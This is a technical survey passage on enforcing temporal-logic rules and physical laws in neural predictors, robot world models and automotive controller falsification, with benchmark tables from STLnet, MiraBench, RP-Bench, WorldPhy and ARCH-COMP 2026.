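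| Resource constraint | 92.00% | 98.34% | 100% |
| Consecutive changes | 75.61% | 97.78% | 100% |
| Correlation | 75.47% | 87.69% | 100% |
| Reasonable range | 56.68% | 83.09% | 100% |
| Existence | 0.84% | 75.64% | 100% |
| Unusual cases | 59.54% | 61.85% | 100% |

In the existence data, each signal equals 1 at a single step and 0 at all others, and the rule requires a value above 0.99 at some step. The plain LSTM almost never predicted such a value. The likely cause is averaging, as with the paths that pass a pillar on either side. A network that cannot predict when the 1 will occur outputs small values at many steps. For unusual cases, training on the rule barely helped, raising the transformer's rate of satisfying it from 20.08% to 20.32%.

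Ma and colleagues write that STLnet also reduced the prediction error for all six rules. This is true for the LSTM, but the transformer's root-mean-square error rose in three rows:

| Rule type | Plain transformer | Trained student | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive changes | 105.2 | 111.7 | 111.7 |
| Reasonable range | 0.124 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Unusual cases | 8.16 | 8.33 | 2.66 |

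Projection cannot have caused the increase in error on the range rule, because moving a value into a range that contains the true value never takes it further from the truth. The increase must have come from training. Projection can increase the error when a rule can be satisfied at any of several time steps, because the teacher may raise the value at the wrong one. On the existence rule, the LSTM's error rose from 1.151 to 1.162 when the teacher corrected the student's output.

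The Beijing data contain hourly readings of six pollutants at 130 locations over a year. STLnet raised average satisfaction of the rules from about 20% to over 70%. For forecasts five steps ahead, the errors were about the same with and without it. At 18 steps, STLnet reduced the error from 162 to 132, so the rules seem to help most when the outcome is hard to predict from the data alone.

### What the projection guarantees

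Only the projection guarantees that a prediction obeys the rule, because it outputs only permitted sequences. The student's loss is a soft constraint. The student's targets also lie exactly on the border of the permitted range, like the two 1s in the example, so small random errors will often put its predictions just outside. Training on a slightly stricter rule, such as x ≥ 1.1, would probably make the student satisfy the original rule more often.

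The guarantee covers only the predicted numbers, not the events they describe. Ma and colleagues list as an advantage that the rules hold even when the prediction is inaccurate, but for a robot this can be a drawback. Suppose a delivery robot's predicted path passes 5 m from its charger, and the rule requires it to reach the charger at some step. The nearest permitted sequence moves a single position to the charger and leaves the others unchanged. With steps of 0.1 s, the robot would have to drive there and back at 50 m/s. A limit on the change between steps would exclude this, but such a limit links neighbouring values, and the published algorithm computes the distance for each value separately.

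The teacher also enforces a rule when the rule is wrong. The paper describes the mall rule as forbidding both large increases and large decreases, but gives the formula as Δx < 1000. If Δx is the signed change, a sudden loss of 5,000 people satisfies it. The supplement has a similar mistake in the rule for unusual cases. In the data, a spike in one signal raises a second signal for the next nine steps. The printed formula lacks a "not", so it requires the second signal to be high after every step *without* a spike, which none of the training sequences satisfies. The experiments probably used the intended formula, since projection lowered the error, but the teacher's reported satisfaction would have been 100% with the printed one too.

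### How alternatives multiply

An "eventually" over 60 steps gives 60 alternatives, and nesting one "eventually" inside another multiplies the counts. If the hospital robot must reach the pharmacy, then the ward, then its dock, and each leg may end at any of 60 steps, the formula F(pharmacy and F(ward and F(dock))) has 60 × 60 × 60 = 216,000 alternatives. STLnet removes redundant alternatives by comparing them in pairs, which here means about 23 billion pairs.

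Putting an "eventually" inside an "always" creates even more alternatives. The correlation rule in the tests requires the signal to be positive at least once and non-positive at least once in each of six overlapping five-step windows. Choosing one step for each condition gives 5 × 5 = 25 combinations per window, and 25⁶, or about 244 million, for all six. Most of these contradict themselves or duplicate others. The rule covers ten steps, and each alternative can require a step to be positive, require it to be non-positive or leave it free, so at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 distinct alternatives remain. For 100 steps, the same bound is 3¹⁰⁰, a 48-digit number.

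Two of the four reviewers on NeurIPS's *STLnet* page (2020) ask about the computation this expansion requires. According to the paper, the expansion runs only once, before training. But the teacher still compares every violating prediction with all the remaining alternatives, both during training and at each final projection.

Another reviewer objected that STL was unnecessary because, on finite sequences with discrete steps, its formulas reduce to first-order logic, which Hu and colleagues had already used in a similar teacher–student method in 2016. STLnet's own list of alternatives is an example of this reduction. But STL lets an engineer write the correlation rule in one line instead of listing thousands of alternatives by hand. The reviewers also criticised the use of a single real dataset and the lack of stronger baselines, and these objections are harder to answer. The published paper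 includes a transformer, but it doesn't compare STLnet with any other method of enforcing rules.

### Training on the robustness value directly

Developers can avoid listing alternatives by adding a term such as max(0, m − ρ) to the loss. This term is zero once the robustness value ρ reaches a chosen margin m. Robustness is computed from minima and maxima, so the software that trains neural networks can calculate how a small change in each predicted value would affect it. Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone (2020), in *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, built a tool called stlcg that does this for any STL formula. Its computing time grows in proportion to the number of operators and at most with the square of the sequence length, so the three-stop delivery rule takes only a few times as long to compute as a one-stop rule.

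Exact minima and maxima give the network little to learn from. In the worked example of the hospital robot, the speed margins were 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 m/s. Their minimum depends only on the 0.1 at step 2, so the gradient is zero at every other step. Leung and colleagues therefore offer smooth substitutes. A common one is

smin(x₁, …, xₙ) = −(1/τ) ln(e^(−τx₁) + … + e^(−τxₙ)),

with the smooth maximum defined as −smin(−x₁, …, −xₙ). The larger τ is, the closer the result comes to the true minimum. With τ = 10, the smooth minimum of the four margins is 0.086, and step 2 receives 87% of the gradient and step 1 receives 12%. With τ = 1, the gradient spreads more evenly, but the smooth minimum is −0.99, which would indicate a violation although the robot never exceeded the limit. The smooth maximum errs in the opposite direction and can make a robot that only came near its goal appear to have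 reached it. A common practice is to start with a small τ and raise it during training.

The original stlcg works through a sequence one step at a time. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) instead handles all steps at once, using masks to hide the values outside each operator's time window. On a graphics processor, this cut computing time by about 95% in one software library and 85% in another. It needs more memory, however, and the amount grows with the square of the sequence length, or with its cube for "until". On an ordinary processor, one version took about nine times as long as stlcg for an "until" formula.

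Kapoor and colleagues also used the robustness value to guide a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a path through many small corrections. The paths had to stay in two regions for set times. Only 52.34% of them satisfied one version of this rule, and 62.50% satisfied another. The rates were this low because the guidance is a soft constraint, which pushes paths toward satisfying the rule but doesn't guarantee it, and no final projection step corrects the paths that break it.

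A mistake in the program that evaluates a formula affects every network trained with it. One reviewer found such a mistake in the pseudocode submitted for STLnet, where the loop for "always" returned an empty list for every formula. The algorithm treats an empty list as a rule that no sequence can satisfy. The published version corrects the mistake. For *GradSTL*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) wrote their definitions in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and generated the code from them. They proved that the derivative is correct and that, as smoothing approaches zero, the sign of the robustness value matches whether the formula is satisfied. The proof therefore does not rule out the sign errors that smoothing causes.

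Their tool also accepts measurements taken at irregular intervals, which stlcg and STLCG++ do not. In a demonstration, a medical robot had to spend five seconds at a cabinet, then five at a patient's bed, and return to its dock, all within 50 seconds. It also had to keep to a speed limit and avoid the furniture. The initial path ran in straight lines through the furniture, and after 500 rounds of adjustment it satisfied the formula at its 50 sampled points. However, this was a single path for a known room, and a policy would have to handle new situations.

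### Robot policies trained on formulas

Policies often learn by *reinforcement learning*, or trial and error with a reward. Using the robustness value as the reward works poorly for long tasks, because the policy receives it only at the end of an attempt and gets little information about which actions helped. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) splits the formula into subgoals with fixed times. For "reach A and reach B, both within 160 steps", it might choose step 35 for A and step 120 for B, then reward progress towards each. STLnet would list all 161 × 161 = 25,921 pairs of times, while TGPO samples some of them and uses a learned estimate of success to find promising ones. Meng and colleagues report that in simulation it improved the success rate by an average of 31.6% over the best competing method. They left out formulas with "or" and those with an "eventually" inside an "always".

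In July 2026, Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, added a logical loss to policies that learn from recorded runs. They consider STLnet's teacher hard to apply to these policies, because a policy that chooses between separate symbols cannot move a prediction slightly towards a permitted range. They instead used LTLf, a version of LTL for finite sequences, with a loss that falls as the estimated probability of satisfying the formula rises. They tested the method on a grid where some cells contain bombs and others are goals.

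Training with the rule "never enter a bomb cell" raised rule satisfaction from 0 to 100% for the Decision Transformer, a type of transformer policy. But a policy can obey this rule by staying still, and this one reached a goal in only half of the runs. Its average reward fell slightly, from −1.345 to −1.435. When the formula also required reaching a goal, the policy satisfied the whole formula every time, and its reward rose to 0.870. These are the best results from several weightings of the loss and at most three training runs. The Trajectory Transformer, another type, improved less, from 35.3% to 49.9% satisfaction for the bomb rule and from 1.8% to 4.7% for the combined rule. Ansarifard and colleagues have no explanation for the difference.

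In *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals*, Zheng, Vasile and colleagues (2026) used STL to train policies for a small drone and a robot arm. They computed the gradient of the smooth robustness value through a physics simulator. This gradient measures how each action affected the outcome, even when the attempt failed. Over long attempts, such gradients concentrate on a few steps and fade elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained 64 policies together, with updates that share improvements between similar policies while also pushing the policies apart. They then selected one policy and judged it with the exact robustness value.

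| Task | One of 64 policies | Policy trained alone | Best of three other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone: unlock | 87.67% | 0% | 0.02% |
| Drone: random cue | 71.93% | 68.63% | 74.33% |
| Drone: ping-pong | 11.30% | 4.03% | 0% |
| Drone: remove two pillars | 5.35% | 0% | 0.78% |
| Arm: random cue | 99.98% | 93.22% | 96.72% |
| Arm: ping-pong | 35.78% | 7.78% | 6.70% |

In the unlock task, the drone must hover in one region for 0.6 seconds, enter a second region within the next two seconds and then return home. It must stay out of the second region until the hover is complete. The other methods learned from rewards that Zheng and colleagues designed with the help of a coding model, so those rewards may explain part of their failure. When the 64 policies trained on a reward of this kind instead of the formula, they still achieved 45.17% on the unlock task. The comparison with a single policy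 is also uneven, because the group had 64 times as much simulated experience.

Zheng and colleagues then trained new policies in simulation for a real drone. In the random-cue task, the drone must first avoid the region that a signal indicates and later stay inside it for half a second. It succeeded in 37 of 60 attempts. In the ping-pong task, it hit the ball into the target twice in 60 attempts but crashed after one of those hits, so its success rate was 1.67%.

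## Robot video world models and violations of physical law

Zheng and colleagues trained their drone policies in a physics simulator, which computes motion from equations and the known shapes and masses of objects. Engineers have to build a simulation for each new scene, and cloth and other soft objects are hard to simulate well. A *world model* is a learned alternative that predicts what a robot will observe after given actions, often as video. Most current video world models use diffusion to turn random noise into a clip. A model is *action-conditioned* if the clip also depends on the robot's planned actions, given as motor commands or text.

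*Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes four uses of these models: producing training data, supplying predictions and rewards for reinforcement learning, testing policies and planning actions. It also warns that objects in the generated videos can appear, vanish or deform in physically impossible ways.

### Testing policies and choosing actions

Tests on real robots are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites one policy whose evaluation took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 attempts. With a world model, the test starts from a single real image. The policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the next frames, and the policy chooses its next action from those frames. When the attempt ends, a person or another network judges from the video whether the robot succeeded. A planner uses the world model to compare predicted videos for several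 candidate actions, then executes the action with the best predicted outcome.

Suppose a gripper closes 2 cm short of a box, but the predicted video shows the box rising with it. A policy test that relies on the video counts this as a success, and a planner that relies on it may choose the grasp. If two of ten candidate grasps would really work, and the model predicts success for both of them and for four of the eight bad ones, a planner that picks at random from those six has a 33% chance of success, compared with 20% for picking at random from all ten. If the model predicted success for seven of the eight bad grasps, the chance would be only 22%.

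### Optimism bias in MiraBench

In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this error *optimism bias*. To measure it, they change an action sequence that succeeds into one that should fail. Optimism bias is the fraction of predicted videos that show the task succeeding, among those for altered actions that actually fail. MiraBench reports *failure preservation*, which is one minus this fraction.

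In one test, a humanoid robot puts an apple in a crate, and three versions of the test alter its commands. The first halves the commands to the left hand from 40% of the way through the sequence, which should make the apple slip. The second causes an early release by cutting those commands to 2% while the hand is carrying the apple. The third bends the wrists by 0.8 radians (46 degrees). If the predicted apple falls in the early-release video but reaches the crate in the other two, the optimism bias for this scene is 2/3 and failure preservation is 1/3.

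MiraBench tests 12 model configurations. Those that accept text get a description of the altered action, such as a grip of only 0.1 newton. A vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, judges each video by voting on seven frames from late in the video. Yang, Shen and colleagues report that their automatic judges agree with human labels more than 85% of the time. The table gives results in percent for seven of the configurations. The GR1 versions of DreamDojo were trained further on recordings of the GR1 humanoid, mostly of successful attempts.

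| Model | Input | Objects stay consistent | Normal tasks completed | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | motor commands | 21.3 | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo 14B | motor commands | 38.7 | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | motor commands | 43.3 | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | motor commands | 53.0 | 92.0 | 12.8 |
| Wan 2.1 14B | text | 51.7 | 58.0 | 87.2 |
| Happy Horse | text | 92.0 | 96.0 | 56.4 |
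| Kling 3.0 Omni | text | 85.7 | 100.0 | 35.9 |

The larger DreamDojo-GR1 completes 92% of normal tasks but preserves only 12.8% of failures. This would be expected if the model had learned how such scenes usually end and made little use of the commands.

DreamDojo 14B completes only 18% of tasks when the actions are good, yet its failure-preservation score implies that it shows success in 87% of videos with bad actions, so the two numbers can hardly measure success in the same way. MiraBench describes a biased video as one that still matches the model's successful baseline video, so the score may partly measure whether the altered commands changed the video at all. The test is also easier for text-conditioned models, because their prompt for the early release explicitly describes the robot letting go before it reaches the crate. Nearly all the failure-preservation percentages match whole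 numbers out of 39, so each is probably based on about 39 videos. The gap between 23.1% and 12.8% would then be four videos.

MiraBench also treats every altered action as a failure without executing it. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) executes its altered actions in simulation or on a real arm. Some of them still succeed, so a model that predicts success for those actions is correct.

### Counting violations in RP-Bench and WorldPhy

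Two other benchmarks count physical violations directly. Their videos are generated from an image and a text instruction, so the benchmarks test whether a predicted scene is physically possible rather than whether it follows from particular motor commands.

*RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of labelled videos, RP-Bench, and an automatic checker, also called RoboProbe. Five generators produced 761 videos of 239 tasks taken from 12 robot datasets. Two people labelled each video for five kinds of violation and settled their disagreements by discussion. The table shows the percentage of videos labelled with each kind of violation.

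| Generator | Object moves without contact | Object appears, duplicates or vanishes | Object passes through a solid | Robot's rigid parts deform | Rigid object deforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 Nano | 19.7 | 12.6 | 10.5 | 73.8 | 23.7 |
| ABot-PhysWorld | 36.9 | 13.8 | 14.6 | 75.0 | 32.8 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 43.2 | 15.9 | 11.4 | 91.7 | 29.4 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 44.8 | 30.4 | 21.6 | 55.6 | 46.7 |
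| Wan2.2 5B | 80.5 | 56.2 | 53.1 | 82.4 | 57.6 |

The first three of the five models were built to model the physical world, and the other two are general video generators. A bent robot arm is the most common error for all five, but an object that moves without contact is probably more harmful to a planner, because it can make a missed grasp look like a success.

*WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 300 tasks. Four annotators rated about 2,000 generated videos, and most of these ratings were used to train a judge called WorldPhyReward. It gives each video a 0 or 1 on six physical criteria and on whether the video follows the instruction, so the maximum score is 7. The physical criteria cover vanishing objects, implausible shapes, joints, interpenetration, contact, and support and motion. Kling 3.0 had the highest average score, 6.60, and CogVideoX1.5-5B the lowest,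 1.10. All 13 models did worst on contact, which requires that an object respond to a real touch, and on support and motion, which requires that nothing hover or fall at the wrong speed. Even Kling 3.0 failed each of these two criteria in about 15% of its videos.

The two benchmarks disagree about particular models. In RP-Bench, objects move without contact in 20% of the Cosmos3 Nano videos and 45% of the HunyuanVideo 1.5 videos. WorldPhy's contact scores imply failure rates of 42% for Cosmos 3 and 40% for HunyuanVideo 1.5. The tasks and definitions differ, and WorldPhy does not state which version of Cosmos 3 it scored. Its judge was also trained on videos of the same 300 tasks, and three of the 13 models it later scored had made some of those videos, which might bias their scores in either direction. The evidence that models make contact errors is more trustworthy than the ranking of the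 models, since people found such errors on one set of tasks and a trained judge found them on another.

### Why these laws are harder to enforce than an acceleration limit

A kinematic layer can guarantee an acceleration limit because it computes acceleration, but a video model outputs pixel colours, not positions, masses or contact forces.

For a box that only the robot can move, the contact rule is easy to write in STL: G(v > 0.01 → d ≤ 0.001), where v is the box's speed in metres per second and d is its distance from the gripper in metres. A simulator provides both signals directly. With video, a program has to find the box, re-identify it after the arm has covered it, and estimate its depth. If an image 640 pixels wide shows 64 cm of table, one pixel covers 1 mm, so a one-pixel error can change whether the rule is satisfied. A gripper between the camera and the box also overlaps the box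 in the image, even if the two aren't touching.

RoboProbe's contact check uses five networks. One outlines the object, another tracks points on it to find when it starts to move, and a third outlines the gripper. A vision-language model then examines close-ups of the moments when the gripper and object are nearest, and a second vision-language model examines 16 frames from the whole video. To detect objects passing through solids, RoboProbe reconstructs both surfaces in three dimensions and sends the suspicious frames to a vision-language model. Averaged over the five violations, RoboProbe scores a video with the violation higher than one without it in 89% of pairs, compared with 83% for Gemini 4 Argon given 16 evenly spaced frames.

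The checker also flags 8 to 18% of real videos, depending on the violation. It flags objects passing through solids in 29.7% of Cosmos3 Nano videos, but the annotators found this violation in 10.5%, so at least 64% of these alarms must be false. A developer could use such a check to rank generators or discard suspicious videos. As a hard constraint, it would reject many correct predictions, and a model trained to satisfy it might learn to produce videos that pass the check but still violate physical law.

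Mass and friction are harder still, because no single frame shows them. Suppose a world model predicts that a box pushed to 1 m/s slides 0.25 m, and that the same box pushed to 2 m/s slides 0.5 m. A sliding box stops after v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 m/s², so the first video implies μ = 0.2 and the second μ = 0.4. Each video looks plausible alone, but they cannot both be correct for the same box on the same table. A planner that used them to choose between the two pushes would be comparing results under different friction.

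In *OneWorld*, He, Ding and Yang (2026) measure whether a video model's predicted futures imply the same physical properties. They fit physical parameters to several futures, first separately and then with one shared set, and call the increase in error the gap. They also trained a network to recognise whether several outcomes could come from the same hidden properties, and used its output as an extra loss term for the video model and as guidance during generation. The average gap fell by 84.3% in three simulated settings (pushing a cube, pushing a rope and pouring water). The constraint is soft, so it does not guarantee consistency, and even consistent futures could all imply the wrong friction.

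### Networks that conserve energy by construction

When the state variables are known, a network can obey some physical laws exactly. Researchers showed this in 2019 with Hamiltonian neural networks. Such a network receives the position q and momentum p of, say, a mass on a spring, and outputs a single number H, the total energy. The software differentiates H to obtain the motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

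The energy then changes at the rate (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q), which is zero for any function H, so even an untrained network conserves the energy H it defines. H may differ from the system's true energy, and simulating the motion in finite steps adds a small error. Lagrangian networks, developed around the same time, learn the difference between kinetic and potential energy from positions and velocities, which are usually easier to measure than momentum.

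Networks that conserve energy suit pendulums and planets better than robot hands. A 2 kg box sliding at 1 m/s has 1 joule of kinetic energy, and friction turns all of it into heat. A network that conserves the box's energy on a level table predicts that it slides forever. Developers can add a friction force that opposes the motion and a term for the motors, which leaves the weaker guarantee that energy rises only when the motors supply it. Dry friction holds a resting box still until the push exceeds a limit. But if the modeled friction force is proportional to speed, it is zero at rest, so the network predicts that even the slightest push moves the box.

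Contact is also a problem, because a smooth energy function can reproduce a sudden change in velocity only by being extremely steep near the surface. A ball that hits the floor at 3 m/s, for example, may leave it at 2 m/s a few milliseconds later. The model must also detect when two surfaces touch. A network working from video would have to estimate the positions and momenta first, and the conservation law would hold only for those estimates.

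### Larger models, different data or explicit checks

*RoboWorld* (2026) identifies contact between objects as a key limitation of its world model and predicts that larger models and better modelling of interactions will reduce the failures. WorldPhy's results give this view some support. From the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2 to the 14-billion-parameter version, the overall score rises from 4.90 to 6.26 and the contact score from 0.56 to 0.79. However, the two versions also differ in design, and Kairos3.1-4B, with 4 billion parameters, scores 5.83, higher than the 14-billion-parameter WoW-1-Wan at 4.76.

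In MiraBench, the larger DreamDojo model keeps objects more consistent than the smaller one but preserves far fewer failures (12.8% versus 48.7%). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 39 videos per model. If the training videos show mostly successes, a larger model may learn more thoroughly that tasks succeed.

Training on failures has a clearer effect. *World Models Dream of Success* altered successful demonstrations, recorded what actually happened, and trained existing world models on the results. In tests on a real arm, the model then predicted something close to success for 33% of failures, compared with 90% after further training on successes alone. With equal numbers of failures, the gap between the values assigned to successes and failures was also larger for altered demonstrations (0.124) than for failures collected by running the policy (0.014). The paper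 also warns against judging a model by reduced optimism alone, because a model that always predicted failure would have no optimism bias but would be useless.

Explicit checks after generation have helped less. Oh and Yun (2026), in *Reference-Free Assessment of Physical Consistency in World Model-based Video Generation*, scored videos of a robot policy by how consistently their geometry and motion held together. They kept the most consistent third, and a vision-language model judged whether the robot succeeded. The average success rate was 74.6%, closer to the real robot's 79.0% than the 66.2% from unfiltered videos. Most of this improvement comes from errors that cancel out:

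| Task | Unfiltered | Filtered | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put eggplant into pot | 70% | 73% | 100% |
| Lift eggplant | 74% | 64% | 75% |
| Put carrot on plate | 48% | 75% | 80% |
| Stack cups | 63% | 79% | 45% |
| Put cup on plate | 76% | 82% | 95% |

The average error per task fell only from 20 to 18 percentage points, and for stacking cups it nearly doubled. The real-world results come from ten attempts per task. Oh and Yun point out that a robot that never touches the object produces a perfectly consistent video, so their filter cannot detect this failure.

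General vision-language models are not yet reliable at judging whether a video is physically possible. *PhysTrace* (Yoo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites near-chance results when these models are simply asked. Its own method has the model describe what should happen next and compares that description with the following frames. This method tells possible from impossible videos 67.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

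On this evidence, scale alone seems unlikely to remove the errors that matter most for choosing actions. Failure data reduces these errors substantially, but a third of the failures in the real-arm test still looked like successes, so a planner would need a separate check before acting.

### Whether plausible videos rank policies correctly

A physically possible video can still show the wrong outcome. In *Dream.exe*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used eight video models to generate videos of a robot doing 101 kitchen tasks, then extracted the robot's motion from each video and executed it in a simulator. Models with the best visual scores often failed, while some with modest scores produced motion that worked. Errors in extracting the motion may have weakened the relationship between scores and success, and seven models had similar average physical-plausibility scores, between 1.89 and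 2.39. The experiment also tests whether the motion in a video works, which is different from ranking policies.

Ma, Wang and colleagues studied policy testing directly, using 324,000 generated video segments joined into full attempts. They concluded that a good evaluator must follow the actions faithfully over a long attempt, which matters more than short-term realism. But their annotators scored each attempt from 0 to 3, with two points for a correct outcome and one for a clean-looking video. A world model can therefore raise its score by producing cleaner videos without predicting more outcomes correctly.

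Neither result shows that a plausibility score from RoboProbe or WorldPhy would predict how well a model ranks real policies. Studies of ranking usually compare predicted success rates with real ones. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) lists several that report the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line. This measure can miss optimism bias completely. If a policy succeeds in reality with probability p, and the world model shows all of its successes and a share b of its failures as successes, the predicted rate is b + (1 − b)p. If b is 0.5 for every policy, those with real rates of 80% and 40% have predicted rates of 90% and 70%. The points lie exactly on a line, so the correlation is 1 even though the predicted rates are too high.

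*DreamTrue* (2026) compared world models' predictions with the true outcomes from a simulator, using 240 action sequences that four policies supplied for two-armed tasks. The line fitted to the baseline model's predictions was 0.919p + 0.087, close to what the formula gives for b = 0.087. Training on altered actions changed the line to 1.032p − 0.009 and reduced the average error in predicted success rate from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points.

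A video model can rank policies wrongly when its bias differs between them. Suppose policy A succeeds 60% of the time and its failures are obvious misses, and the model shows 10% of them as successes. Policy B succeeds 50% of the time and fails by letting objects slip, and the model shows 60% of those failures as successes. The predicted success rates are then 64% for A and 80% for B, which puts the worse policy first. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) raises the related concern that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new one that reaches unfamiliar states or exploits an error in the model.

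A world model can also predict a policy's overall success rate well but misjudge when the policy stops working. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested world models on pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate, measured in a conventional simulator, dropped from one scene to the other. The world models understated the drop in 95.2% of cases. An engineer who relied on them to find the conditions in which a robot is safe to use would set the limits too wide.

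## Searching for requirement violations in engine and transmission controllers

Car makers also need to know where a controller stops working, and for engines and gearboxes they usually have simulators built from equations. They can use falsification to search these simulators for requirement violations. Engineers developed falsification for controllers without learned parts, but it needs only the simulator's inputs and outputs, so it also works when the simulated system contains a neural network.

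### Two benchmark systems

The automatic-transmission model comes from MathWorks, which makes the simulation software Simulink, and represents a car with four gears. Its inputs are the throttle (0 to 100) and the brake (0 to 325). Its outputs are the car's speed v in miles per hour, the engine speed ω in revolutions per minute (rpm) and the selected gear. Hoxha explains in *Benchmarks for Temporal Logic Requirements for Automotive Systems* that the model is difficult for reachability tools because gear changes depend on the car's state, the driver's inputs and the elapsed time.

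The second system comes from Toyota. In *Powertrain Control Verification Benchmark* (2014), Jin, Deshmukh and colleagues published three models of an engine's fuel control, because researchers had few open examples of industrial controllers. The controller must keep the ratio of air to fuel close to a target, since the ratio affects emissions, fuel consumption and torque. The signal μ is the relative error in this ratio. With a target of 14.7 parts of air to one part of fuel, μ = 0.007 means the ratio is off by about 0.1.

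ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, uses both systems in its falsification category. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, list these requirements among others:

| Name | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| AT1 | G[0,20](v < 120) | The car stays below 120 mph for the first 20 seconds |
| AT6b | G[0,30](ω < 3000) → G[0,8](v < 50) | If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car stays below 50 mph for the first 8 |
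| AFC29 | G[11,50](−0.007 < μ < 0.007) | From second 11 to second 50, the air–fuel ratio stays within 0.7% of its target |
| AFC27 | G[11,50]((rise or fall) → G[1,5](−0.008 < μ < 0.008)) | After a sudden throttle change, the ratio is within 0.8% of its target one second later and stays there for four more seconds |

In AFC27, a "rise" is a change in throttle angle from below 8.8 to above 40 degrees within 0.05 seconds, and a "fall" is the reverse. Under another rule, AT51, whenever the gearbox shifts into first gear during the first 30 seconds, it must stay there for at least 2.5 seconds.

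The simulated systems can violate all five rules, which makes the rules useful for comparing search tools, but a manufacturer would not necessarily use them. Volvo Cars keeps its own specifications confidential, so *Industrial Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lidén Eddeland, Donzé and colleagues, 2020) gives anonymised versions rewritten for the transmission model.

### The search loop

An input to the transmission model consists of a throttle curve and a brake curve. To make the search manageable, a program describes each curve by a few values at fixed times, called *control points*, and interpolates between them. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses seven throttle values and three brake values, spread evenly over 50 seconds and joined by smooth curves, so each input is a list of ten numbers.

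The program simulates the car with one such list and computes the formula's robustness value. For AT1, this is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds. An optimiser then picks the next list in search of a lower value. This repeats until the value is negative or the simulation budget runs out.

Suppose the first input produces a peak of 96 mph and the second a peak of 113 mph. Their margins below the 120 mph limit are 24 and 7 mph, so the optimiser continues searching near the second input. If a little more throttle raises the peak to 117 mph, the margin falls to 3 mph and the optimiser moves in that direction. A yes-or-no check would have returned "satisfied" for all three inputs, so it could not have guided the search.

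Two real inputs from Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues show how close together the final steps of a search can be. Full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards gives a peak speed of 119.6 mph and a robustness value of 0.42. The third control point is at 16.7 seconds and the fourth at 25, so the throttle is already falling when the 20 seconds end. Full throttle at all seven points gives a peak of 120.2 mph and a value of −0.21, which is a violation.

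Tools differ mainly in how they choose the next input. Some use simulated annealing, which makes small random changes to the input and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum. Others fit a fast approximate model to the simulations so far, search that model for a violation, and check the result in the simulator.

### Where the search stalls

The robustness value can guide the search only if it changes as the inputs approach a violation. For AT51, it mostly stays the same and then drops suddenly when the rule is broken, because the gear is a whole number. A gearbox that stays in first gear for 2.6 seconds gets the same value as one that stays for 20 seconds, although the first nearly broke the rule. The time robustness of Donzé and Maler would distinguish the two cases.

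Mixed units cause a different problem. AT6b is violated when the engine stays below 3,000 rpm and the car still exceeds 50 mph, and its robustness value is the larger of (peak ω − 3000) and (50 − peak v). Consider two inputs:

| Input | Peak engine speed | Peak car speed | Two margins | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,100 rpm | 49 mph | 100 and 1 | 100 |
| B | 2,900 rpm | 20 mph | −100 and 30 | 30 |

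The optimiser ranks B ahead of A, although A would violate the requirement with only slightly fewer revolutions and 1 mph more. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.03 for A and 0.6 for B, which puts A first. The competition tool ForeSee avoids the comparison by measuring the margin for some parts of a formula and treating the others as true or false. It uses a tree search to decide which parts to measure.

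Some violations also occupy only a tiny part of the input space. If violating AT1 required the first four throttle values to exceed 95, a random input would meet this condition once in 160,000 tries, even without any condition on the brake. In the competition, ten runs of up to 1,500 random inputs each found no violation of AT1. ATheNA, which combines the robustness value with a score that an engineer designs for each rule, also found none in ten runs, although its score for AT1 rewarded high throttle and low braking. A single simulation at full throttle would have found the violation. A search tool should probably always test the extreme values of every input first, since this takes very little computation.

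### Results of the 2026 competition

Eight tools took part in 2026. Each had ten runs per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run. The table gives the mean number of simulations that successful runs needed to find a violation when the inputs could change only in steps. If some of the ten runs failed, the number that succeeded is in brackets.

| Tool | How it chooses inputs | AT1 | AT51 | AT6b | AFC27 |
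|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | at random | none found | 20.5 | 472.2 | none found |
| ARIsTEO | approximate model, refined after each failure | none found | 13.5 | 981.8 (4) | 5.9 |
| ATheNA | simulated annealing with an engineer's score | none found | 85.9 | 293.6 (9) | 242.2 (9) |
| CRLFal | reinforcement learning | 30.7 | 40.7 | 53.3 | no result |
| FlexiFal | decision tree fitted to robustness values | no result | 77.5 | 265.0 | 32.6 |
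| ForeSee | tree search over the formula | 472.6 (8) | 34.0 | 252.4 | 2.5 |
| GLLMPro | suggestions from GPT-5 | 1 | 36.4 | 316.7 (9) | 1.3 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimisation | 1,131.7 (5) | 10.1 | 782.2 (6) | 101.8 |

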